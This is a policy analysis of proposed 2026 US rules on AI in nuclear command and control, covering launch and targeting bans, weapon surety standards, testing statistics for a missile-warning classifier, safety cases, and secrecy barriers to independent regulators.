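In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee included a provision in its draft of the 2027 NDAA that would bar AI and autonomous systems from any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". The Arms Control Association traces the idea to a bipartisan group that proposed it in 2023. The draft would also set wider rules for autonomous weapons, taken largely from a bill by the Democratic senators Jack Reed and Chris Coons, which the Republican majority accepted. These rules make the directive's vague phrase somewhat more specific. Operators would have to be able to supervise a system, stop it and take manual control, and the system would have to keep records of how it selected targets. At the same time, the committee urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of these technologies.

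The committee did this work in closed session and approved the bill by 18 votes to 9, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 NDAA*. The list of votes in the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Summary* (2026) shows that the nine opponents included Kirsten Gillibrand, Elissa Slotkin and Mark Kelly, who had sponsored AI bills of their own. Their votes are weak evidence of their views on the AI provisions, because the bill also set missile numbers and military pay, and a senator could have opposed it for many other reasons.

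Slotkin's AI Guardrails Act would forbid the Pentagon to use AI to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon, and would also limit autonomous killing and domestic surveillance. Gillibrand's *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* (S. 4656), introduced in the U.S. Senate on 2 June, would ban the use of AI to select nuclear targets as well as to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. The committee left the targeting ban out of its draft.

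| Measure | Launch or detonation | Choice of nuclear targets | Warning and decision support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Section 1638, in force since December 2024 | Policy that a human must act | Not mentioned | General policy on safeguards only |
| Senate committee's draft NDAA | Bans AI in the decision | No ban | No nuclear ban |
| Slotkin's bill | Bans AI launch and detonation | No ban | No nuclear ban |
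| Gillibrand's bill | Bans AI in the execution | Bans AI selection | Minimum requirements, if the defense secretary designates the use |

The committee's ban covers the decision to launch, while Gillibrand's covers executing the launch. If a model decided on a launch and an officer merely turned the key, that would break the committee's rule but might comply with Gillibrand's, because a person executed the launch. Major General Neuman of Global Strike Command said he wanted AI to pick the radio links that carry a president's launch order. The committee's rule seems to allow that, because the president still makes the decision. But a lawyer could argue that Gillibrand's prohibits it, because delivering the order is part of executing the launch.

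The committee's phrase can also be read too broadly. A ban on using AI "for" a launch decision could cover a summary that the president reads before making one. The senators presumably did not mean to ban every analytical tool in the warning centre, but a programme lawyer and a regulator could disagree about which tools the ban covers. A better clause would forbid any automated system to decide on a nuclear launch or detonation, or to create, alter or release an order for one, unless an authorised person has made that specific decision. Message routing would then be legal, though it would still need approval.

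Gillibrand's definition of AI is also a problem because it could cover old optimisation programs that match warheads to targets by fixed rules, as well as learned models. The definition comes from a 2020 statute and includes machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions towards goals that people set. Read literally, her targeting ban might therefore apply to software that planners have used for decades. If Congress wants to ban that software, it should do so explicitly. Otherwise, the ban should specify learned models.

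### Gillibrand's middle category

The more useful part of Gillibrand's bill for a regulator is the part that bans nothing. It creates a class of "high-consequence" applications, which the Pentagon could not put into operation until a senior official had confirmed that they met eight minimum requirements:

- realistic testing, including against an adversary where feasible
- a legal and policy review
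- written documentation of the intended use, known limits and ways of failing
- procedures for operators to override the system or turn it off
- fallback procedures for when it fails
- logs that investigators can use afterwards
- monitoring once it is in service
- suitable training and doctrine

This is a decent start for the launch classifier. The fallback requirement is probably the one crews would neglect. They can always switch the classifier off, but after two years of reading its labels they may have lost the habit of reading the raw infrared data, so a regulator should make them practise without the classifier.

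Two qualifiers weaken the scheme. The Pentagon has to complete the eight items only "as appropriate to the application", which could let it skip one. The accountable decision-maker must have the information needed to understand the system's important outputs, but only "to the extent technically feasible". With a neural network, very little may be feasible, so the duty would shrink as the model became harder to understand. It would make more sense to treat an output that nobody can explain as a reason to restrict the use.

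A worse problem is that NC3 is missing from the list of categories that the secretary must designate as high-consequence, even though the bill's definition mentions it as an example. The list covers support for lethal targeting, certain cyber operations, autonomous weapons and some domestic analysis, plus any other category that the secretary thinks could cause harms such as death, major mission failure or "strategic surprise". A classifier that missed a real launch would certainly cause a strategic surprise, but the secretary would still have to choose to designate it, and one who wanted the system quickly might not. Moving NC3 from the definition into the mandatory list would fix this with a one-line change.

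The bill also contradicts itself. The first entry on its list is AI used for selecting nuclear targets or executing a nuclear launch, so the bill sets conditions for approving uses that another section bans. A court or a Pentagon lawyer would probably let the ban prevail, but a regulator should not have to rely on that. The U.S. Senate text also binds only the Defense Department, so it does not cover the Energy Department's work on warheads.

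Senator Adam Schiff's bill, the U.S. Senate's *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026* (2026), applies to weapon systems that use AI to generate, rank or recommend targets or courses of action. It would miss the classifier for the same reason the directive does, but two of its ideas are worth borrowing. Senior officials would review a system before fielding and also before formal development, when changing the design is still cheap. The system would also have to give operators timely feedback on the quality and sufficiency of its input data, so a crew looking at a score of 0.97 would also learn that glare had obscured much of the sensor's view.

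### The position in December 2026

None of these bans was law when negotiators produced the compromise text of the 2027 NDAA. That text was still an unnumbered House bill, and its opening titles do not show what happened to the launch ban. In the U.S. House of Representatives version, the research title would set up regional test hubs and a pilot programme on tools for securing the data in AI systems. None of that title's section headings concerns nuclear uses of AI, but this is weak evidence that the limits were dropped, because the Senate committee had put them in another part of its bill. The U.S. Senate's *Senate Bill 4784* (2026) groups them with its cyber and AI provisions, under headings that include human oversight of the use of force and a "prohibition on use of certain artificial intelligence".

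Anyone who wants to rely on the ban needs to check that it is in the enacted law. The joint explanatory statement that accompanies each year's Act is also worth checking, because negotiators usually record there which provisions they dropped and whether they want a briefing instead. A request for a briefing would not bind the Pentagon as a ban would. Without an enacted ban, the relevant statute is still section 1638, which gives a regulator no power to stop anything.

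### What a launch ban leaves out

In November 1979, NORAD's screens showed simulated data of a large Soviet attack as if it were real. Fighter aircraft took off before officers realized the mistake. No computer had authority to launch a weapon that night, and none of the 2026 proposals would have changed what happened.

Several AI systems could together produce the same kind of error. Suppose a model that reads satellite photographs for conventional forces reports that an adversary's mobile missiles have left their garrisons. Another tool attributes a satellite failure to jamming. A third drafts the morning intelligence summary and links the two events, which makes them look like preparations for a first strike. An hour later, the launch classifier labels a glint of sunlight as a launch. A president who already expects an attack is told that one has begun and orders a response. Because a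 human gave the order, nobody has broken the launch ban. Shanahan's warning about AI shaping what commanders believe is about this sort of chain, in which three of the four systems are not nuclear.

The boundary between nuclear and conventional systems is also getting harder to draw. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, the committee's report on its bill asked for an assessment of options for a family of missiles able to carry either kind of warhead, and for a briefing on a national centre for "conventional-nuclear integration". With such a missile, a model could produce a target list for a conventional strike that planners later copy into a nuclear option. Applying Gillibrand's ban would then require deciding whether AI had selected the nuclear targets, which nobody could do by checking which programmes have "nuclear" in their names.

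A launch ban is still worth having. The armed forces would give up almost nothing, the ban would stop a future administration from gradually automating launch decisions, and other governments can copy it. The danger is that Congress passes it and assumes nothing more is needed.

### Sorting uses by consequence and distance

A regulator can sort most uses by asking how bad the worst credible result of a wrong output would be, and how strong the checks are between that output and an irreversible decision. The strength of the checks depends on who can reject the output, what independent information they have, and how much time they have. A person who could in theory object, but has only 40 seconds and no other source of information, is a very weak check.

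The regulator would trace where each of a system's outputs goes, including into other software, and apply the strictest treatment that any of those uses requires. If the classifier's score also steers the radar, the regulator would have to assess the classifier and the radar together. Whenever the operator connects an output to something new, the regulator would have to decide again whether to ban, restrict or leave the system alone.

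The Federation of American Scientists has proposed that the Pentagon adopt a standard risk assessment for adding AI to NC3. This would be an improvement, because otherwise each programme office will assess its own system by its own method. But the results would depend on which failures the assessors imagine, and the Federation's own workshop ranked early warning among the lower-stakes uses. It therefore seems safer to categorise each use by consequence and distance, and to use the risk assessment to set the conditions within each category. That way, a low estimated probability of failure would not put a warning system in the same category as a payroll program.

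Herbert Lin, a Stanford University specialist in technology and security policy, argues that governments should weigh the benefits of nuclear AI as well as its risks. He is right that people tend to end the discussion too early when "nuclear" and "AI" are mentioned together. A tool that gives a president five more minutes to think, or that finds a cracked component before it fails, makes nuclear war or an accident less likely, so refusing it also puts people at risk. The balance of benefits and risks is different for each use.

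| Use | Worst credible result | Distance from the decision | Treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch execution | Nuclear attack that no leader ordered | None | Ban |
| Target selection | Attack on the wrong place, or a much larger war than the leader intended | Months in peacetime, minutes in a crisis | Ban on making the choice; approval for supporting analysis |
| Launch classifier | False warning, or a missed attack | A duty crew and, some minutes later, radar | Approval before use |
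| Summarising language model | Leader acts on a false picture | Often none, if the reader has no time for the sources | Approval if it serves nuclear decision-makers; never their only source |
| Predictive maintenance | Usually a late repair; for a few parts, an accidental detonation | Usually weeks, with physical inspection | Ordinary rules; approval for parts that prevent detonation |

In 2019 two American deterrence specialists, Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, defended automating launch execution. They argued that faster and stealthier missiles might leave a president too little time to respond, and that the United States might need an automated system to carry out decisions made in advance. Their worry about time is reasonable, but retaliation does not have to be quick if enough weapons survive the first attack, and submarines at sea are very hard to find. Automation would save a few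 minutes in a real attack, but in a false alarm those minutes may be the only time anyone has to catch the error. Even on Lin's terms, automated launch execution is an easy case for a ban.

Target selection is harder to decide on. A model might find a way to destroy a command post with a smaller weapon and far fewer civilian deaths, and in peacetime planners have months to check its work. But in a crisis, a model that keeps re-ranking targets as intelligence arrives could present a new list every few minutes, and the officer approving it would have no time to do more than agree. Whoever builds the list also shapes the choices a president sees. If the model drops the limited options because they score badly, the president may never learn they existed. So Gillibrand's ban seems right for the choice of targets itself. Calculations that support the choice, such as where fallout would drift, could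 go ahead with approval, as long as planners can reproduce the results by another method.

The launch classifier has large benefits and could do enormous harm, so it belongs with the uses that need approval. The objection that strict rules for new AI will keep older, less reliable systems in service is strongest here. Old systems do fail, as in June 1980, when a faulty computer chip at NORAD produced false warnings of incoming missiles. If a regulator demands years of evidence for the classifier and none for the software it would replace, the worse system could stay in service.

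The regulator can meet that objection by comparing the classifier's record of false alarms and missed launches with the existing system's. It can also gather evidence by running the classifier alongside the old software before any crew depends on it. But the comparison has to cover the whole warning chain. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the old software raises 12 false alarms a year and the radar fails to rule out one in 1,000 of them. Then 0.012 false alarms a year get past the radar, or about one every 83 years. The classifier cuts the false alarms to 2 a year. But if its scores also steer the radar, the radar might fail to rule out one in 50, which lets 0.04 a year through, or one every 25 years. Although the crew would see far fewer false alarms, the country's leaders would face a false warning more than three times as often.

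A language model that only summarises reports can still mislead a leader in a crisis. A summary helps a president who has ten minutes and 40 reports to read, but with no time to read the originals, the president may believe a summary that omits something important, and nobody may catch the omission. A regulator could reasonably leave a model alone when it condenses training manuals and require approval when the same model is used to brief a warning officer. The conditions for approval should include a link from each claim to the report behind it and a separate briefing by a human analyst. Congress is at least familiar with the idea of tracing a model's claims to their sources, since the committee's bill had a section headed "Derived sourcing requirements for artificial intelligence outputs".

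Predictive maintenance can mostly follow ordinary rules. If a model wrongly predicts that a pump will last another year, a technician will usually notice, and the missile may be out of service for a week. The exceptions are parts that prevent an accidental detonation, because a false "healthy" reading could lead staff to cancel the inspection that would have caught the fault. For these parts, the regulator should require approval and keep physical inspections on their existing schedule until the model has proved reliable enough to justify a change. Maintenance software can also begin to influence launch decisions without any change to its code. If Strategic Command starts using its forecasts to tell a president which missiles will work, the regulator should treat those forecasts as part of the strike options.

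## Setting the safety requirements and the evidence for them

Before approving the launch classifier, the regulator has to decide how often it may be wrong and what would count as proof that it meets that limit. The weapons themselves provide a precedent. The US government publishes the maximum probability of accidental detonation it will accept, and its engineers have spent half a century learning to argue that a weapon meets that limit without needing a million drop tests. Much of what they learned is useful for AI. But their confidence depends on simple hardware whose physics they understand, and a neural network has no equivalent.

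### The standards for the weapons

The Department of Defense's *DoD Nuclear Weapon Systems Surety Program* (2024) contains four surety standards. In shortened form, the armed forces must prevent:

- a weapon in an accident, or one that a crew jettisons, from producing a nuclear explosion
- anyone from deliberately arming, launching or releasing a weapon without a proper order
- anyone from arming, launching or releasing a weapon inadvertently, in normal conditions or credible abnormal ones
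- unauthorised access or actions, physical or digital, that could lead to the loss or unauthorised use of a weapon

The fourth standard used to require only "adequate security". According to the Department of Defense's *DOD Reissues Nuclear Weapons Systems Surety Program Standards*, the standards had not changed in substance since 1960, and the revision was meant to cover digital threats. The new wording takes effect only after the armed services revise their own manuals. The instruction defines "prevent" as minimising the possibility of an event, without absolute assurance that it won't happen.

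The Department of Energy order *Nuclear Explosive and Weapon Surety Program* (August 2026) sets numerical safety limits for nuclear weapons. Until a weapon receives the signals that enable it, the chance of a premature nuclear detonation must not exceed one in a billion over the weapon's lifetime in normal conditions, or one in a million per accident. If an accident, such as a crash, sets off the weapon's conventional explosive at a single point, the chance of a nuclear yield above the equivalent of four pounds of TNT must also be no more than one in a million.

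These limits are known as the Walske criteria, after Carl Walske, the Pentagon official who set them in a 1968 letter. In *One in a Million, Given the Accident*, the Sandia engineer Jason Weaver describes the confusion that preceded the letter. An early Pentagon study had assumed the public would tolerate accidental nuclear explosions about as often as major natural disasters, and arrived at acceptable probabilities of one in 100,000 per year for hydrogen bombs and one in 125 per year for atomic bombs. By the late 1960s, different offices were quoting probabilities without saying whether they meant one weapon or the whole stockpile, or a year or a lifetime. Some assumed an accident had already happened, while others included the probability of one. Walske specified the units in his letter along with the limits.

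AI suppliers create the same confusion when they advertise a model as "99.9% accurate". For the launch classifier, that could mean 99.9% of all detections, nearly all of which are easy, or 99.9% of the difficult ones. A model could also score 99.9% while missing half of all launches, because launches are so rare that missing them barely affects the average. A regulator should set separate limits for false alarms and missed launches, and say whether each applies per detection, per launch or per year.

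The Walske criteria also show that a government can publish a safety target and keep the evidence secret. The one-in-a-billion target is public, but only people with the right clearances can see the designs and test results behind a claim to meet it. The Department of Energy also keeps some requirements against deliberate unauthorised use in a classified attachment. According to the Federation of American Scientists, a 1957 Sandia report on acceptable accident odds became available only after the author Eric Schlosser obtained it through a freedom-of-information request.

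A published target has limited value if outsiders cannot tell whether the weapons meet it. *A Limit to Safety* (Borrie, 2014), a paper for the UN's disarmament research institute, seems right to argue that the nuclear states' secrecy about their safety records makes the risk of detonation hard to assess and weakens their claims that deterrence is safe. Still, publishing the number lets legislators debate whether it is strict enough and makes it harder for officials to relax it quietly when a programme runs late.

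### How engineers justify one in a million

Weapon engineers do not establish these odds by testing finished weapons. *The Enhanced Nuclear Detonation Safety Theme* (Wolfgang, 2012), another Sandia paper, explains that a failure rate of one in a million is almost impossible to verify because the tests would use up far more parts than the laboratories would ever make. Engineers instead put two safety subsystems in series, each with a failure rate of no more than one in 1,000. If the two fail independently, the chance that both fail is the product of the two rates, which is at most one in a million.

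The subsystems are deliberately simple. A metal barrier keeps stray electricity away from the parts that could set off the weapon. A switch called a strong link lets the arming signal through that barrier only if the switch receives a complex pattern that is very unlikely to occur by chance. If the pattern is wrong, the switch locks in the safe position. Another part, the weak link, is designed to fail in a fire before the barrier or the switch does, and the weapon cannot detonate without it. Engineers do not have to predict every fire, because they know which part will fail first.

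The multiplication is valid only if the safeguards are independent, and an accident in January 1961 shows how badly that assumption can fail. A B-52 bomber broke apart over Goldsboro, North Carolina, with two hydrogen bombs aboard. Weaver recounts that one of the bombs had four safety mechanisms, and the breakup and fall damaged or activated three of them. A single low-voltage switch prevented a detonation. If each mechanism failed once in 100 accidents (an invented figure), multiplication would put the chance of all four failing at one in 100 million. But in this accident three failed together from a shared cause, known as a common-cause failure, so the chance of all four failing was really one in 100.

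The Department of Energy's order requires two independent safeguards, each able to interrupt every credible path to an accidental detonation. If two safeguards work only in combination, they count as one. An operation that lacks the second safeguard can go ahead only if a named senior official approves it. The order also ranks removing a hazard above adding equipment to guard against it, and equipment above written procedures. That ranking suits AI well. For example, disconnecting the launch classifier from the software that steers the radar is a better safeguard than a notice reminding the crew that the two are connected.

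### What carries over to learned software

The four surety standards would probably not apply to the launch classifier. The Department of Defense's instruction defines a nuclear weapon system as the weapon, the means of delivering it, and the associated people, procedures and support equipment. A missile-warning satellite is none of these. For nuclear command and control, the instruction refers to a separate classified directive, so outsiders cannot know whether that directive limits false warnings.

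The Department of the Air Force's *Safety Design Criteria for Nuclear Weapon Systems Software* (2020) goes somewhat further. It covers software that handles data used to target, arm, launch or authorise the use of a nuclear weapon, as well as software that interfaces with it, and it provides for independent analysis of the code. The manual probably would not cover a classifier that only puts a label on a screen, but one that fed a targeting tool directly might be covered. The manual's definition of software includes data and configuration files that affect how a weapon system operates, so a file of neural-network weights should count, even though it contains no programmer-written instructions.

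Extending these rules to the classifier would be easier than meeting them. A bomb is in a safe state when it does not explode, but a warning system has no obvious safe state, because a false alarm and a missed launch are both dangerous. Weaver suggests that command and control could borrow more fail-safe features from weapon design, as long as they do not hamper legitimate messages. The nearest equivalent for the classifier is a third label, "cannot classify", with the raw infrared data then passed to the crew. This label helps only if it is rare, because a classifier that used it for every difficult case would have a low error rate but be of little use.

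Engineers also cannot predict from first principles how the classifier will fail, as they can with a weak link. Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues (2025), in *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications*, describe how performance can fall quickly when conditions differ from the training data, even in ways a person would consider irrelevant. They also describe how, if a team trains a model on many environments but tests and adjusts it in only one, each adjustment can make it worse in the others. For the launch classifier, a year of tuning on northern summer skies might degrade its performance over the winter Pacific, and nobody would know until a detection came from there.

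Weapon engineers have had surprises of this kind too. When Sandia's safety group began testing components in fires and crashes in the late 1960s, it found that basic assumptions about them were wrong. Circuit boards melted and shorted, and impacts forced switches closed. The engineers could then redesign the parts around a few physical principles, but no such principles exist yet for neural networks.

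JSP 936, the British Ministry of Defence's November 2024 directive on dependable AI, sets general rules for AI across the ministry and throughout a system's life. It makes named senior officers responsible for how their parts of the organisation use AI. A nuclear regulator should also name responsible officers, because someone has to sign for the remaining risk. But JSP 936 is mostly about how to manage AI projects, and it sets no maximum failure rate. Two teams could follow it equally well, and one team's classifier could still raise ten times as many false alarms as the other's.

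Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026) reviewed 240 documented testing practices in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, the most detailed recent work on the testing itself. They identify eight assumptions about a system that established methods rely on, including that its behaviour is repeatable, that old test results remain valid until someone changes the system, and that a person can supervise it. They argue that AI agents weaken all eight. An agent that remembers past work may behave differently next week even though nobody has updated it. It also chooses its own sources, so testers cannot list its inputs in advance.

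Their analysis excludes conventional machine learning, so it does not directly cover the launch classifier. The classifier is easier to assess in most respects, because its weights stay fixed between updates, its inputs have a set format, and each answer is right or wrong. A regulator could therefore approve a classifier on evidence that would be far too weak for an agent doing the same job.

### What a clean test record proves

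If the classifier's true false-alarm rate is p, the chance that it gets through n independent tests without a false alarm is (1 − p)ⁿ. A regulator can reject any value of p that would make a clean record less than 5% likely. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ equal to 0.05 gives a value of p very close to 3/n when n is large, so after n clean tests the regulator can be 95% confident that the rate is below 3/n. The table shows how many tests this takes, and how long they would last if the satellites sent the classifier 100 heat sources a day, an invented figure.

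| Highest acceptable false-alarm rate | Clean tests needed | Time at 100 a day |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 1 month |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 10 months |
| 1 in a million | 3 million | 82 years |
| 1 in a billion | 3 billion | 82,000 years |

Testing can therefore feasibly show a false alarm rate of one in 10,000, but not one in a million. A single false alarm during the tests raises the number of tests needed for one in 10,000 from about 30,000 to about 47,000. If the developers retrain the model to fix the error, the count starts again because the model is new. The regulator also has to know about every attempt, because a model whose true rate is exactly at the limit still has a 5% chance of producing no false alarms in the tests. A contractor who submitted 20 such models could expect one to pass.

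These limits have been known since at least 1993, when Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA examined whether anyone could verify software for aircraft controls to one failure in a billion hours. A billion hours is about 114,000 years, far too long to test. They also rejected the popular shortcut of having separate teams write several versions of a program and multiplying the failure rates, because nobody could show that the versions failed independently. The same year, software reliability specialists Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini concluded that if all anyone knows about a program is that it has run for ten years without failing, it has only about an even chance of running for another ten.

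The calculation also requires the tests to be independent and to resemble real use. A thousand glints off the same bank of cloud in one week provide far less evidence than a thousand independent tests. Suitable tests are even harder to get for launches. To show that the classifier misses no more than one launch in 100, the regulator would need about 300 launches without a miss. Countries launched more than 250 space rockets in 2024, but about half were SpaceX Falcons taking off from a few American sites. Detecting those is little evidence that the classifier would detect a missile leaving a submarine at night.

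No satellite has ever recorded a nuclear attack. Conventional wars provide some data, as when Iran fired nearly 200 ballistic missiles at Israel in October 2024, but a long-range missile burns for longer and looks different. Developers can simulate three million detections overnight, but these only test the classifier on the glints and flames that the simulator's programmers thought of. A regulator should require extensive simulation because it helps find faults, but should not count simulated detections towards the 30,000.

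The regulator can at least test a narrow claim about a language model that summarises reports for a warning officer. Testers could assemble 3,000 sets of reports, hide in each a fact that the officer would need to know, and count how often the summary leaves it out. People should mark at least the summaries that decide whether the model passes, even if a second model marks the rest, because automated judges can be unreliable. Richard and colleagues cite research in which changing an agent's written reasoning, but not its actions, raised the false-positive rate of these judges by up to 90%.

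### What an alarm means

A false-alarm rate of one in 10,000 sounds excellent, but it does not mean that an alarm is almost certainly real. That also depends on how rare attacks are. Suppose that one heat source in a million is a real attack, that the classifier catches 99% of attacks, and that it raises a false alarm for one in 10,000 of all other sources. (This leaves aside space launches and missile tests, which crews can usually identify by other means.) The probability that an alarm is real is then:

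(0.99 × 0.000001) / (0.99 × 0.000001 + 0.0001 × 0.999999) ≈ 0.01

That is about 1%. The table shows why, with counts for 100 million heat sources passed through the classifier and then through a radar system with the same error rates.

| Stage | Real attacks | False alarms | Chance that the alarm is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier raises an alarm | 99 of 100 | 10,000 | 1% |
| Independent radar agrees | 98 | 1 | 99% |
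| Radar that shares 10% of the classifier's false alarms agrees | 98 | 1,000 | 9% |

The classifier alone flags 99 real attacks and raises 10,000 false alarms. An independent radar system repeats only one of those false alarms, so when the two agree, an attack is about 99% likely. But if a shared weakness makes the radar system repeat 10% of the classifier's false alarms, 1,000 of them remain and the probability falls to about 9%. Even a 1% overlap would reduce it to about 50%. In each case, the crew would see only that the two systems agree.

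Two independent systems checking 100 heat sources a day would both be wrong about the same one roughly once every 2,700 years. If 10% of their errors overlapped, this would happen about once every three years.

The result also depends on the assumed share of detections that are real attacks. At that rate of detections, one in a million would mean an attack every 27 years, which is more often than the historical record suggests. If the true share is one in a billion, even two independent alarms make an attack only about 9% likely. In a crisis the share may be far higher, and at one in 10,000 a single alarm means about a 50% chance of attack. The classifier detects only heat, which doesn't show which share applies. Its display should therefore never present a score of 0.97 as a 97% chance of attack.

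### No shared model across sensors

The regulator should therefore forbid any model to contribute to both a warning and its confirmation. Running the same network on satellite and radar data would break this rule, as would adapting one pretrained model for both jobs or training two models on labels from the same flawed archive. Shared software that cleans the data before it reaches either model is just as dangerous and much easier to overlook. The Department of the Air Force's *Safety Design Criteria for Nuclear Weapons Systems* (2020) similarly requires the system to make it impossible for any one operator to send the authorization and launch command alone.

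In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, Lin gives the best historical argument for this rule. He thinks that an AI combining all the warning sensors would almost certainly have taken the 1979 training tape for a real attack, because a realistic tape supplies everything the sensors would show. Someone had to look outside the data to see that it was false. Two separate models might also have failed if the tape had fed both, so the confirming system needs its own data path from sensor to screen as well as its own model.

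Engineers can reasonably object that a single model that combines infrared and radar data may recognise a faint missile that neither sensor could identify alone, so forbidding it could mean missing real attacks. The crew could still use such a model for additional information, as long as its output does not count as confirmation and cannot change what the two separate systems report. Requiring the two systems to agree also means missing more attacks, since two systems that each catch 99% of attacks will both catch only about 98%. A warning from only one system should therefore still reach the crew, marked as unconfirmed.

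Measuring independence directly is about as hard as testing for a false-alarm rate of one in a million. To show that the radar system repeats no more than 1% of the classifier's false alarms, the regulator would need about 300 of those false alarms, none of which the radar repeated. Since the classifier produces one false alarm per 10,000 detections, collecting 300 would take about three million detections. The evidence will therefore have to come mostly from the design: different physical signals, separate training data, separate teams, and no shared processing. Testers can add to it by searching for situations that fool the classifier and checking whether they also fool the radar system. This would not give a reliable percentage of shared errors, but even a few would be reason enough to refuse approval.

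### What goes into the safety case

The developers should present all this in a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough for a stated use. Richard and colleagues divide such a case into claims, evidence and the argument that connects them, and they consider the argument the weak point for agents. It can be weak for a classifier too. "No false alarms in 30,000 tests" is evidence and "safe over the winter Pacific" is a claim, and somebody has to explain why the first supports the second. The main claims for the launch classifier might look like this:

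| Claim | Evidence | What would undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| No more than 1 false alarm in 10,000 detections | 30,000 clean detections that the developers never used | A new satellite, or a region missing from the tests |
| No more than 1 missed launch in 100 | 300 clean launches of varied types from varied places | Most of the launches involve one type of rocket |
| Radar confirms independently | Design review and a search for shared errors | The classifier's score starts to steer the radar |
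| Crews catch wrong labels | Trials with planted errors | Crews know when to expect an error |
| Crews can work without the classifier | Regular shifts with it switched off | New staff who have never done so |

Bloomfield (2026), in *Understanding*, warns that preparing a safety case can become a matter of producing documents, a problem that gets worse as AI tools write more of the text. A case can be fluent and consistent even if nobody involved understands the system. He proposes that participants in a decision write a personal statement of what they understand, which others can challenge. For the launch classifier, the regulator could ask the responsible officer to explain, without notes, what would make the classifier fail and how the crew would notice, and an officer who cannot answer should not sign the approval.

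**Operating limits.** The case has to state the conditions the evidence covers, including the satellites, regions, seasons and types of missile. The software should check these limits itself and show "cannot classify" when a detection falls outside them. Some limits are easy to check, such as the satellite's identity or the angle of the sun. It is much harder to recognize that a missile is unfamiliar, because a lack of training on similar missiles may itself lead the classifier to label it confidently. The crew therefore needs access to the raw data even when the label looks certain.

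Lin considers an application less risky if people and systems can keep working competently without the AI. For the classifier, this means keeping the old threshold software running in parallel as a fallback and showing its alarms separately. Otherwise, a wrong "not a launch" could hide a missile that the old software would have reported. Running both will annoy crews, because they will still see many of the old false alarms. That is probably worth it for the first few years, after which the operator would have enough records to argue for switching the old software off.

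A regulator should require evidence that the crew's oversight works. Research reviewed by Richard and colleagues suggests that people monitor a system less closely as it becomes more reliable, and that the time available to intervene often predicts success better than experience does. They also point out that approval rates rise both when a system improves and when approving becomes a habit, so a crew that accepts 99.9% of labels may be judging them skillfully or paying little attention.

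Testers can tell the two apart by planting errors. On a realistic simulator, they would occasionally insert a wrong label and record whether the crew rejects it, how long that takes, and how often the crew rejects correct labels. They could give crews 60, 90 and 180 seconds to see how much time a real check needs. If crews caught all of 30 planted errors, the same arithmetic as before would put their miss rate below about 10%, which is hardly reassuring but much better than an assumption. The errors must be rare, perhaps one per crew per month, because frequent errors would make crews unusually alert. The simulator must have no connection to the live warning network, since test data on live screens caused the 1979 alarm.

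For every detection, the system should log the raw measurements, the exact version of the model, the score, what appeared on the screen, and what the crew did and when. Developers tend to log the model's output and forget to log what the crew saw, which may differ if the display rounds a score or drops a warning. The system must also keep the detections it labelled "not a launch". These are by far the largest part of the record, so someone will want to delete them to save space, but they are the only place to look for missed missiles.

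The classifier has to be retested after every update, because test results apply only to the weights that were tested. Retraining on a few hundred new examples can change its answers on detections that seem unrelated to those examples, so nobody can assume an update is minor before testing it. Much of the retesting is quick, because a computer can replay years of archived detections in a few hours. But developers learn from each replay which cases the model gets wrong, and adjust it until it passes. After several rounds the archive has in effect become training data, and a clean result no longer supports the 3/n calculation. The regulator therefore needs a set of detections that the developers never see, and has to add new ones regularly.

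An urgent repair cannot wait the ten months it takes to collect 30,000 new detections. The operator could instead go back to the last approved version, or to the old software, while the new version runs silently beside it. This will sometimes leave a known fault in place, and the regulator would have to decide whether that fault is worse than an untested fix.

The classifier's performance can also change while its weights stay the same, for example because a sensor ages or another country fields a missile with a different fuel. Richard and colleagues suggest giving test evidence an expiry date and naming someone responsible for the remaining uncertainty. For the launch classifier, approval might last two years, and end sooner if a satellite is replaced, a new type of missile appears, or false alarms exceed the agreed rate. With 100 detections a day and a limit of one false alarm per 10,000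 detections, the operator should expect no more than about four false alarms a year. Eight in six months would be strong evidence that something had changed.

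## How secrecy gets in the way of an independent check

Suppose the safety case for the launch classifier rests mainly on a result of no false alarms in 30,000 tests. The regulator asks the programme office for the 30,000 detections with their labels, a description of the training data, the model itself, and every failure report since the classifier went into service. Even if the officials want to help, secrecy rules may prevent them from handing over most of this material or explaining why they can't.

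### Where the request can stop

The regulator can use the reply only if someone there has the clearance to read it. If the machine-learning specialist is still waiting for clearance, the regulator will probably send a lawyer who already has it. The lawyer can confirm that the safety case has all its chapters and signatures but cannot rerun the model with a different threshold, so all the questions in the finished review would be about paperwork.

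Even after the specialist has a clearance, the programme office can decide that a safety reviewer needs to know the results but not the data behind them. If it sends only a slide that reads "false-alarm requirement met", the regulator cannot check whether the detections came from one quiet summer or from every region and season. The regulator's report will then give percentages without counts, all copied from the programme's slides. The Safety Board had much the same problem when the Energy Department withheld its work schedules.

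The government keeps the existence of some special access programmes secret, so the regulator may not know that there is anything to ask for. If the classifier takes data from five satellites and one belongs to such a programme, the regulator would approve the classifier on evidence from the other four. An inspector might notice the gap, but only by comparing the crew's logs with the satellite records. If the logs show 36,500 detections in a year and the records of the four known satellites add up to 31,000, the classifier is getting data from another source.

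Restricted Data rules barely apply to the classifier itself, but its test archive might include flights of American missiles, with notes on the warheads they were built to carry. An inspector would need access under the Atomic Energy Act to read those notes, and the Pentagon could not declassify them on its own. The easy solution is to leave out the whole file, but the regulator then loses data from some of the few real launches available. The regulator might notice that all the missing files came from the same test range.

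Sometimes the programme office does not have the information the regulator wants. If the Pentagon bought only a licence to run the model, the contractor may keep the training records and treat them as trade secrets. A federal employee who discloses a company's confidential information without legal authority commits a crime, so officials are cautious even with other agencies. The most serious loss is the number of earlier attempts, because the regulator needs it to judge whether the model passed by luck. It is a warning sign if the office forwards the question to the contractor and comes back with an advertised accuracy figure.

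Failure reports can be harder to get than test results, because each one describes a way to fool the system, and they may not exist at all. In *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, Senators Hart and Goldwater (1980) reported that NORAD had kept no records of how often its computers and communications equipment sent out false information. Its spokesmen thought it happened two or three times a year.

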